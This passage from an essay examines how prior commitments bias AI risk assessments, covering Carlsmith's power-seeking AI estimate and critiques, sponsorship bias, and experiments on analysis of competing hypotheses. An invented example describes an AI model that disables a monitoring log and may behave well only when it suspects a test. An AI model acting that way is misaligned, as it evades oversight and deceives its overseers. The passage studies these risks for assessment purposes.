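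Prior commitments may also affect when people stop checking their work. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,065 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six trials in which a teaching method had worked, then analysed invented data from a seventh. The data file used the number 99 to mark a missing test score, and anyone who left the 99s in got a false result. Applicants were randomly assigned to see first either a false result that resembled the earlier trials or one that showed the method doing harm. Among the 805 who could run the basic analysis, about 7.6% spotted the mistake when the result resembled the earlier trials. The surprising result raised that by about 1.4 percentage points, an increase of nearly a fifth but only borderline significant. Over 90% missed the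 error in both groups, so carelessness accounted for far more of the missed errors than selective checking did.

The applicants had no reason to want the method to work, so Ferman and Finamor were measuring confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and overweight evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A developer that expects its model to be safe will probably look harder for a software fault behind an alarming test result than behind a clean one. A campaigner who expects the model to be dangerous will probably look harder for a fault behind the clean result.

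The last choice is how to word the result. Carlsmith called a risk of about 5% "disturbingly substantive", but could have described the same estimate as a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of disaster. "Experts cannot rule it out" and "there is no evidence that it will happen" can describe the same state of ignorance.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith printed every number, so the effect of a slight lean is easy to see. The second column below gives the original probabilities. The other two show the results of multiplying or dividing the odds of every premise by 1.5, a factor chosen only for illustration. For example, a premise at 40% has odds of 2 to 3, so multiplying by 1.5 gives even odds, or 50%.

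| By 2070 (each premise assumes those above it) | Carlsmith | Odds × 1.5 | Odds ÷ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans | 65% | 74% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 86% | 73% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 31% |
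| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 74% | 55% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 31% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 11%** | **about 2%** |

The two tilted authors' final estimates differ by more than a factor of five, although neither author moved any premise by more than 10 percentage points. Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which considerations were most salient. Combining low-end and high-end figures for the premises gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%. An author could therefore tilt every premise and still stay within their own honest uncertainty. Outside reviewers have since differed from Carlsmith on single premises by much more than 10 percentage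 points.

Checking the premises one at a time wouldn't help much. If a critic persuaded the more alarmed author to lower one of the 50% figures back to 40%, the answer would fall only from 11% to 9%. A tilt shows up as all six numbers leaning the same way, but an honest author with good reasons to think AI dangerous would produce the same pattern.

Carlsmith discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and expected this to distort the estimate in ways that would be hard to correct. The probabilities include a rough allowance for this distortion, but readers can't judge whether the allowance was the right size because they can't see how large it was.

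### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put his chance of winning it at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any one stage a probability near 100%, so an author can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

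Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format.

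Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to imagine that they have. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI is hard to control and each of six bad steps has a 90% chance. In the other, AI is easy to control and each step has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the world where AI is hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance and the later ones about 90%. Multiplying the first step's 50% by these gives the correct answer, 27%.

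Carlsmith anticipated the objection and added a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep the two consistent. Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival, but listed ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. Soares replied that the real test was to list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. These might be at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a careful research culture. Giving them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put humanity's chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares offered the numbers only as an illustration, but the example shows that splitting an argument can raise the estimate of catastrophe as easily as lower it.

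In reply, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen, and that the skill is in finding the real divisions between them. He added that squeezing an argument into one or two steps can hide how much it assumes. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, also defends the method, which he had used to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. He argues that going through the steps forces people to think about each one. In response to the objection that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, Kaufman said that he had wanted cryonics to work and that, before building the model, he had set the probability at which he would sign up.

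Soares was right that the format can bias an answer, but the format explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares gave the premises of the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. His quick estimates for the six-premise version came to 69%. Splitting the argument further lowered his answer by 8 percentage points but left it more than 60 points above Carlsmith's. Most of that gap comes from different beliefs about AI, such as how hard it is to make safe and whether a first disaster would frighten governments into acting.

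Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022 without giving new figures for the premises. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith had mentioned possibly raising the fifth premise, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage may be closer to losing control altogether than the original 40% implied. Changing only that premise would have meant raising it to about 78% to reach a total of 10%, so Carlsmith probably raised others too. The revision brought Carlsmith's estimate closer to the views of the people he talked to most. Good arguments and social pressure would both have had that effect, and we can't tell from the doubled total which was responsible.

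### Sponsors, employers and favourite therapies

Medicine has enough completed studies to measure how a stake in the result affects findings. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies favoured a treatment, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored ones did, multiplying the odds of a favourable result by about 1.7. This comparison concerns how often studies favour a treatment, not anyone's probability for a premise, but it suggests that 1.5 isn't an outlandish figure.

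Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on standard checks of quality, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may lie in choices that those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. Different companies' trials contradicted each other about which drug was better. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that bias also affects how conclusions are worded.

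These comparisons can't prove that money caused the difference, since companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that are likely to succeed. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and randomly assigned them to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. The gap reached 0.85 of a standard deviation for some offenders on a psychopathy checklist that requires a lot of judgment. It was smaller on a scale that mostly counts facts such as previous convictions.

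This is the most useful result for AI risk assessment, because the experts were professionals estimating danger and were randomly assigned to a side. A risk assessment for loss of control resembles the psychopathy checklist much more than the count of convictions. The experiment compared the two sides only with each other, so it doesn't show which was closer to the truth. Lawsuits may also encourage partisanship more than a research organisation does.

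A stake can be intellectual as well as financial. Psychotherapy researchers often compare a therapy they developed or practise with one they don't. In 2013 Thomas Munder and colleagues pooled 30 meta-analyses and found a moderate correlation, about 0.26, between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and how well it did in their trials. Part of this may not reflect bias, because researchers tend to adopt therapies that have worked for them. The finding is still relevant to AI risk assessment, because sceptical academics and safety researchers have similar allegiances.

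### Many teams, one set of data

Another way to measure the effect is to give many researchers the same data and see whether their opinions predict their answers. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The analysts' prior beliefs didn't readily explain the differences in their results.

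A larger project seemed at first to support the same conclusion. Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In 2022 the organisers reported that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the spread.

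Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the project and disagreed. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects of immigration on support for welfare, and teams against it reported more negative ones. The gap was as large as the difference between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates. About two-thirds of it came from combinations of five technical choices, including whether to measure immigration as the number of foreign-born residents or as yearly arrivals. The 2022 analysis had held such choices constant, which would hide any bias that worked through them.

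The finding has not held up well. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that it depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. That coding in effect removed four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the theory. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the newsletter post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of the 84 models they tried. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

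The critics have the better case on the evidence so far. Only nine of the 71 teams were against immigration, and without adjustments the average results of the two camps barely differed. It also isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration should want. A reader commenting on the newsletter post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that nobody assigned the researchers' views at random and that the true effect could be anywhere from small to large. They had also run 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser threshold for significance. The critics, also a pair of researchers, tried a large set of models on the same 71 teams and came to the opposite conclusion.

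The project does show how widely competent people's results can differ when they have the same question and data. An author assessing AI risk also chooses the question, the data and the experts, so prior commitments have more ways to influence the result. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before they see the results, would remove some of these. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of Murrie's experiment on AI risk, with evaluators randomly told that they work for a developer or for a campaign group, so we can still only guess how far commitments shift assessments in this field.

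## Analysis of competing hypotheses and other structured techniques

Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to stop analysts from reading every new fact as support for what they already think. Many now train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures for exposing and testing reasoning. In some, analysts list the assumptions behind their conclusion, and in others a colleague has to argue against the prevailing view. The technique that best fits risk assessment is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which analysts use when they have one question, several possible answers and a lot of mixed evidence.

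Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA and described it in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought that analysts often accept a hypothesis because they have found evidence for it, and don't change their minds enough when that evidence turns out to be wrong.

For years these techniques were optional for analysts. That changed after US agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001 and then wrongly concluded that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, which helped to justify the 2003 invasion. Some of the evidence came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had lied about working on Iraq's biological weapons programme. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made structured techniques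 compulsory in US intelligence work, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. A 2009 US government handbook calls ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence for this.

### The eight steps and the scoring rule

An analyst using ACH works through these steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
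4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine it.

The best idea here is in step 3, where the analyst works across a row and judges how well the same fact fits each hypothesis. This is close to estimating a likelihood ratio. A fact that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however alarming or reassuring it sounds.

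Step 5 wastes much of this work because it counts only negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Four of the five items strongly support A, and almost nothing supports B. But B ranks higher because its negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2.

Bayes' rule gives a very different answer. Suppose that each positive point doubles the probability of the evidence and each negative point halves it. The ratings for A add up to 6, which multiplies the probability by 64. The ratings for B add up to 0, which leaves it unchanged. If the items are independent, the evidence favours A by 64 to 1. Even someone who initially thought B ten times as probable as A should now think A about six times as probable as B.

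The rule seems to come from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. That point applies to universal laws. "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" and "this AI model is dangerous" are claims about single cases, and one contrary fact rarely refutes either.

The total, and therefore the preferred hypothesis, also depends on how freely an analyst uses −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count somewhat more strongly against B. They all give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. An analyst who gives B three ratings of −2 gets −6 and prefers A. One who uses −2 twice and −1 once gets a tie, and one who saves −2 for extreme cases gets −3 and prefers B. The method also has no step for priors, so it treats a hypothesis that was very unlikely to begin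 with the same as the rest.

### What a committed author can still change

Suppose a developer's safety team and a campaign group both use ACH to decide whether a new AI model would sabotage its users' work if it thought nobody was watching. They agree on two hypotheses and four facts, all invented for this example.

| Evidence | Developer: would not sabotage | Developer: would sabotage | Campaigner: would not sabotage | Campaigner: would sabotage |
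|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passed the standard sabotage tests | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Its written reasoning often mentions that it may be in a test | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| It switched off a monitoring log in 3 of 1,000 trial runs | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Staff have used it for three months without a known incident | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−3** | **−3** | **0** |

Each side ends up with the answer it started with, and each can defend all of its ratings. The developer thinks a model inclined to sabotage would probably have failed the tests, while the campaigner thinks it would have recognised them as tests and behaved well. Counting the positive ratings too, and doubling the ratio for each point, widens the disagreement. The developer's ratings then favour "would not sabotage" by 32 to 1, and the campaigner's favour "would sabotage" by 64 to 1. A better scoring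 rule can't correct ratings that already lean towards the author's preferred answer.

The matrix does show where the two sides differ. Three of the four rows depend largely on whether a model inclined to sabotage would behave well while people were watching, so the two sides could look for evidence on that question. But each side has counted its own belief about it three times, as though the rows were independent.

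Authors can also choose how to divide the evidence into rows. If the developer lists five sabotage tests separately, with the same rating for each, the total against "would sabotage" goes from −3 to −11. If the campaigner lists the three log incidents separately, the total against "would not sabotage" goes from −3 to −7. People using ACH are prone to this kind of double counting even when they have no reason to cheat. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent. This tendency was stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

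Step 4 gives an author a reason to delete inconvenient facts. The campaigner gave a 0 under both hypotheses to the three months without an incident, so the rules allow them to remove that row. Removing it doesn't change the campaigner's totals, but it hides a fact that many readers would have given some weight.

The choice of hypotheses matters too, because a vague hypothesis is hard to contradict and so gets few negative ratings. For example, good behaviour can't count against "the model would sabotage but always hides it", nor can bad behaviour count against "some unexplained software fault is responsible". Such hypotheses would have less of an advantage under Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis that allows for almost any result can't make the actual result very probable.

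### Experiments with ACH

By 2024 there were only about six published experiments on ACH, and one of the earliest used the most realistic task. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. (They republished the study in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.) The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman ramming the gunpowder in too hard, static electricity, and a deliberate act by the gun captain. Half of the participants used ACH. All of them read the evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the causes after each batch.

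Confirmation bias would show up as a correlation between people's confidence in a cause and how strongly they thought the next batch of evidence supported it. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH may therefore help beginners, but each of the four groups had only five or seven people. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the ACH users rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end.

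Mandel and colleagues ran a larger test with a known right answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts read about a man captured in an invented region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They knew 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that he belonged to each tribe as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, in the same order.

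The same analysts also wrote down their working. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined it separately in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. The table combines the main results of the two papers.

| Measure | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
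| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the 12 facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Analysts who took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Analysts who picked the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |

The ACH users were slightly less accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They were far better at recognising which facts were useful, which suggests that working across the rows does what Heuer intended. But this didn't lead to better probabilities. Analysts using no set technique tended to give more accurate probabilities if they judged usefulness well, but this connection was almost absent among ACH users.

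The scoring rule can't fully explain ACH's poor results, because most people didn't follow it. Only 5 of the 25 ACH users relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as their training required, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Using both sides was sensible, but it means the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, not as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues also found that only one ACH user applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence.

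Karvetski and Mandel used evidence more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence consisted of police opinions worded as "likely" or "highly likely" and tips from informants of varying reliability. The cases had no right answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's conclusions agreed with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH made no significant difference to most of these measures. When people judged essentially the same case twice, with the labels swapped, their answers differed by an average of 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, which is borderline evidence that ACH made judgments less reliable.

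Among ACH users, evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss still moved the scores about 30% as much as completely reliable evidence. The researchers didn't measure this in the other group, so ACH may not be the cause. The result is still a reason to be wary of filling a matrix with weak items, because three or four worthless tips could cancel out one good one. In an AI risk assessment, a long list of ambiguous chatbot transcripts could cancel out a well-run experiment.

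Other teams have also found little benefit from ACH. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith tested the version that the UK Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the Iraq case. ACH didn't significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. In 2020 Enide Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, whether or not they had ACH training, and only about a third of those with the training used the matrix.

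In 2024 some of the researchers behind the British experiment reported that people may need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. They gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets tasks that showed how they weighed evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH requires. In a separate experiment with 161 university students and staff, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the matrix had hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of the ACH layout. This is a single result, but anyone drawing up a matrix could try the reversed layout without extra work.

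### Making probabilities consistent and averaging them

The biggest improvement in the British experiment came from correcting the answers afterwards. The four tribes covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but for most analysts they came to much more. Mandel and colleagues replaced each set with the closest one that did add up. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% come to 120%, so they would take 5 points off each. This reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

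These figures overstate how much the analysts knew. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 0.14, lower than the typical analyst's even after correction. Averaging tends to pull extreme answers towards the middle, and when the researchers averaged randomly generated answers, the error fell by a similar amount. But the average of the analysts' answers had a lower error than answering 25% for every tribe, and it ranked the tribes more accurately as more analysts were added. Random answers showed no such improvement, so some of the gain came from combining real information.

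AI risk assessors can make the same correction in a minute. An author might separately estimate a 20% chance that a model sabotages work deliberately, a 50% chance that it causes damage only through mistakes, and a 60% chance that it does neither. These add up to 130%, and dividing each by the total gives about 15%, 38% and 46%. Checking the sum matters most when an author has divided a danger into parts. In two experiments from 2005, Mandel asked students for the probability of a terrorist attack, either as a whole or divided into attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else. On average, the probabilities of the two parts added up to 2.4 times the probability of the whole. An author committed to a conclusion could therefore raise an estimate by listing more routes to disaster, or more routes to safety, without noticing anything wrong.

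Neither correction removes a shared bias. A set of probabilities can add up to 100% and still be badly skewed, and averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. Ten members of the same safety team or the same campaign group may all lean the same way. Still, interest in combining structured techniques with forecasting is growing. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that US analysts would make better judgments about the future if their agencies brought the two closer together.

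### The case for structured techniques

Supporters of ACH value it partly because it makes reasoning visible. Heuer wrote that a matrix can show colleagues exactly where they disagree, and the sabotage example supports this. A matrix is less useful as a record of how someone reached a conclusion. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 ACH users gave a final answer that didn't match their own matrix. The researchers could check the working of 16 other analysts, and all 16 gave answers that matched it. However, 15 of the 25 ACH users tested whether their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one of the others. Readers of a risk assessment would benefit from that check whatever method the author used.

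Some evidence also comes from real intelligence reports. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a pilot study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed a limited sample of them. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest, although their assumptions and logic weren't always clear. The study reached no firm conclusions, and analysts who use the techniques may be more thorough to begin with. But covering a broader range of outcomes is valuable in AI risk assessment, where it is easy to leave out a threat.

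In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on 12 structured techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted, because the early experiments were very small, had mixed results and often lacked a suitable comparison group. They are right about those experiments, and the results of later, larger ones have been mostly unfavorable to ACH.

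A stronger defence is that the experiments used artificial tasks, since real analysts don't receive a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages for every fact. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. Their reply is only partly convincing. The tribe task gave everyone the hypotheses and the evidence, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. It also supplied exact percentages, which ACH users had to convert to a five-point scale. The complaint about percentages doesn't apply to the graffiti cases, but they too came with a list of hypotheses.

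ACH's critics also have prior commitments. Mandel is an author of several of the unfavourable papers, and the team behind the 2018 experiment predicted that ACH wouldn't improve accuracy. Whitesmith's and Maegherman's separate results make it less likely that the critics' expectations produced the findings. On the whole, the evidence supports asking how well each fact fits each hypothesis, but it doesn't support adding up the negative ratings.

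### Training people to avoid bias

Agencies can also try to reduce bias by training analysts instead of changing the procedure. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested this on 71 contributors to the national risk assessment of an unnamed European country. These analysts estimate the probability and impact of disasters such as floods, pandemics and wars, which is very similar to AI risk assessment. Fifty-six gave valid answers both before and after the training.

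The training took about 40 minutes. The analysts heard a short lecture on biases, then worked through a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Questionnaires before and after the training measured whether people looked for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong or only for evidence that would confirm it. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount among the analysts and the master's students who took the same training. Some bias remained, with the analysts still averaging at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

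The comparison group of students had the training too, so it wasn't a control group. Without untrained people who took both questionnaires, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice, or from having just heard a lecture about which answers to avoid. The researchers swapped the two versions of the questionnaire between participants, so the improvement isn't simply due to an easier second version. They tested people only in the same session and never checked whether participants' risk estimates became more accurate. The analysts had finished the national assessment before the training, so the training couldn't have affected it.

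Dhami and colleagues mention a longer-lasting effect from 2015, when Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that playing a specially designed video game once reduced biases for at least two months. The game gave players examples, practice and personal feedback. Morewedge also co-wrote the 2025 study, so the kind of allegiance that affects psychotherapy trials is possible here.

Simpler instructions may be enough for some purposes. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to imagine how they would have judged evidence if it had pointed the other way. This made them less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. A developer who sees a model pass a test could ask whether the test would have seemed convincing if the model had failed, and a campaigner who sees a model fail could ask the same about a pass.

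Training can also teach people to do the arithmetic. Mandel asked intelligence analysts to give probabilities for two options and then choose between them. Karvetski and Mandel report that before brief training in Bayes' rule, only 53% chose the option they had called more probable in all eight problems, and 83% did afterward. The training used diagrams that turn percentages into numbers of cases. For the safety test described near the start, an evaluator would picture 1,000 AI models, of which 100 are dangerous. Sixty of the dangerous models and 810 of the safe ones pass the test, so about 7% of the models that pass (60 of 870) are dangerous.

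### Participants without a stake

The participants in these experiments had no reason to want a particular answer. A British analyst gained nothing if the captured man came from one tribe rather than another, and the national risk analysts had no stake in their questionnaire answers. The experiments therefore measured how well ACH and training deal with confirmation bias and confusion, but hardly tested how well they deal with motivated reasoning.

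ACH might help committed authors more than neutral ones, because it makes them write down alternatives they would rather ignore. But it might also help them less, because an ACH matrix consists almost entirely of judgments, and in Murrie's experiment with forensic experts, taking a side affected scores most where the scoring required the most judgment. The USS Iowa task required 180 ratings, for 60 items of evidence and three hypotheses, so small biases in individual ratings could add up, as they can across Carlsmith's six premises.

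Researchers could test whether ACH reduces the effect of an evaluator's stake by repeating Murrie's design with AI evaluators and having half of each side use the technique. If the two sides' estimates were closer together among the ACH users than among the others, that would be the first good evidence that it does.

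## Assigned dissent and rival teams

A matrix of evidence still leaves the author to supply the other side's case. Organisations often try to get a stronger version of that case by having someone argue against the prevailing view. There are four common ways to do this, and they ask people to do different things:

| Practice | What people do |
|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | The author asks how they would have judged the same evidence if it had favoured the other side, or lists reasons why their conclusion may be wrong |
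| Premortem | Everyone involved imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why |
| Devil's advocacy | A group assigns one member to attack its preferred conclusion, whatever that member really thinks |
| Rival team | A second group receives the same evidence and writes its own assessment |

### Arguing against yourself

Telling people to be fair reduces bias less than giving them a specific question to answer. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible and asked others how they would have judged a study if it had found the opposite result. The question corrected more of the bias, both when students read the two death penalty studies from the 1979 experiment and when people tested their impressions of someone's personality. This fits the bias blind spot, since people who already feel fair see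 nothing to change when told to be fair but can still answer the question.

Asking for too many objections may backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten saw the real outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard. An author who struggles to find a tenth objection may likewise conclude that the assessment is sound, so two or three good objections are a better target.

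The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project starts, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons on their own, then reads them out one at a time. The leader uses the list to improve the plan. People can mention a weakness without seeming disloyal, because the exercise requires it.

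In a 1989 paper, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for an event when they treated it as certain, while placing it in the past or the future made little difference. Klein cited the paper for his claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but the study examined what kinds of explanation people gave, not whether the explanations were correct.

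In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full premortem technique on 178 people, who evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if they had been too confident, and the result doesn't show that their forecasts became more accurate.

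This matters for risk assessment because a team doing a premortem imagines only failure. A team that imagines its AI model causing a disaster will think of more routes to disaster, and its risk estimate will probably rise whether or not it was too low. In a more balanced version, which nobody seems to have tested, the team would imagine that its assessment had turned out badly wrong, once because it was too high and once because it was too low.

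### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

The best evidence for devil's advocacy is a 1990 meta-analysis by the management researcher Charles Schwenk. In a typical experiment, people read about a company's problems and recommended a strategy. The experiments usually compared devil's advocacy with an "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing decisions on staff experts' analyses and proposals. Participants with a devil's advocate also received a critique of the expert's proposal. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments. Schwenk had helped run several of the original experiments, so he had some stake in the result.

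A related technique, dialectical inquiry, adds a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that both techniques had improved group performance compared with the expert approach.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic is as useful as a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, about how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance and presented as other people's. Two of these people favored low compensation, as the participant did. In some versions a third, person B, argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

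*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate in an earlier study mainly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. The 2001 experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate by the number and quality of solutions participants produced. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. So even an advocate who believed the argument was less useful once everyone knew that someone had assigned it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

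*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports similar results from experiments with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and some didn't, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

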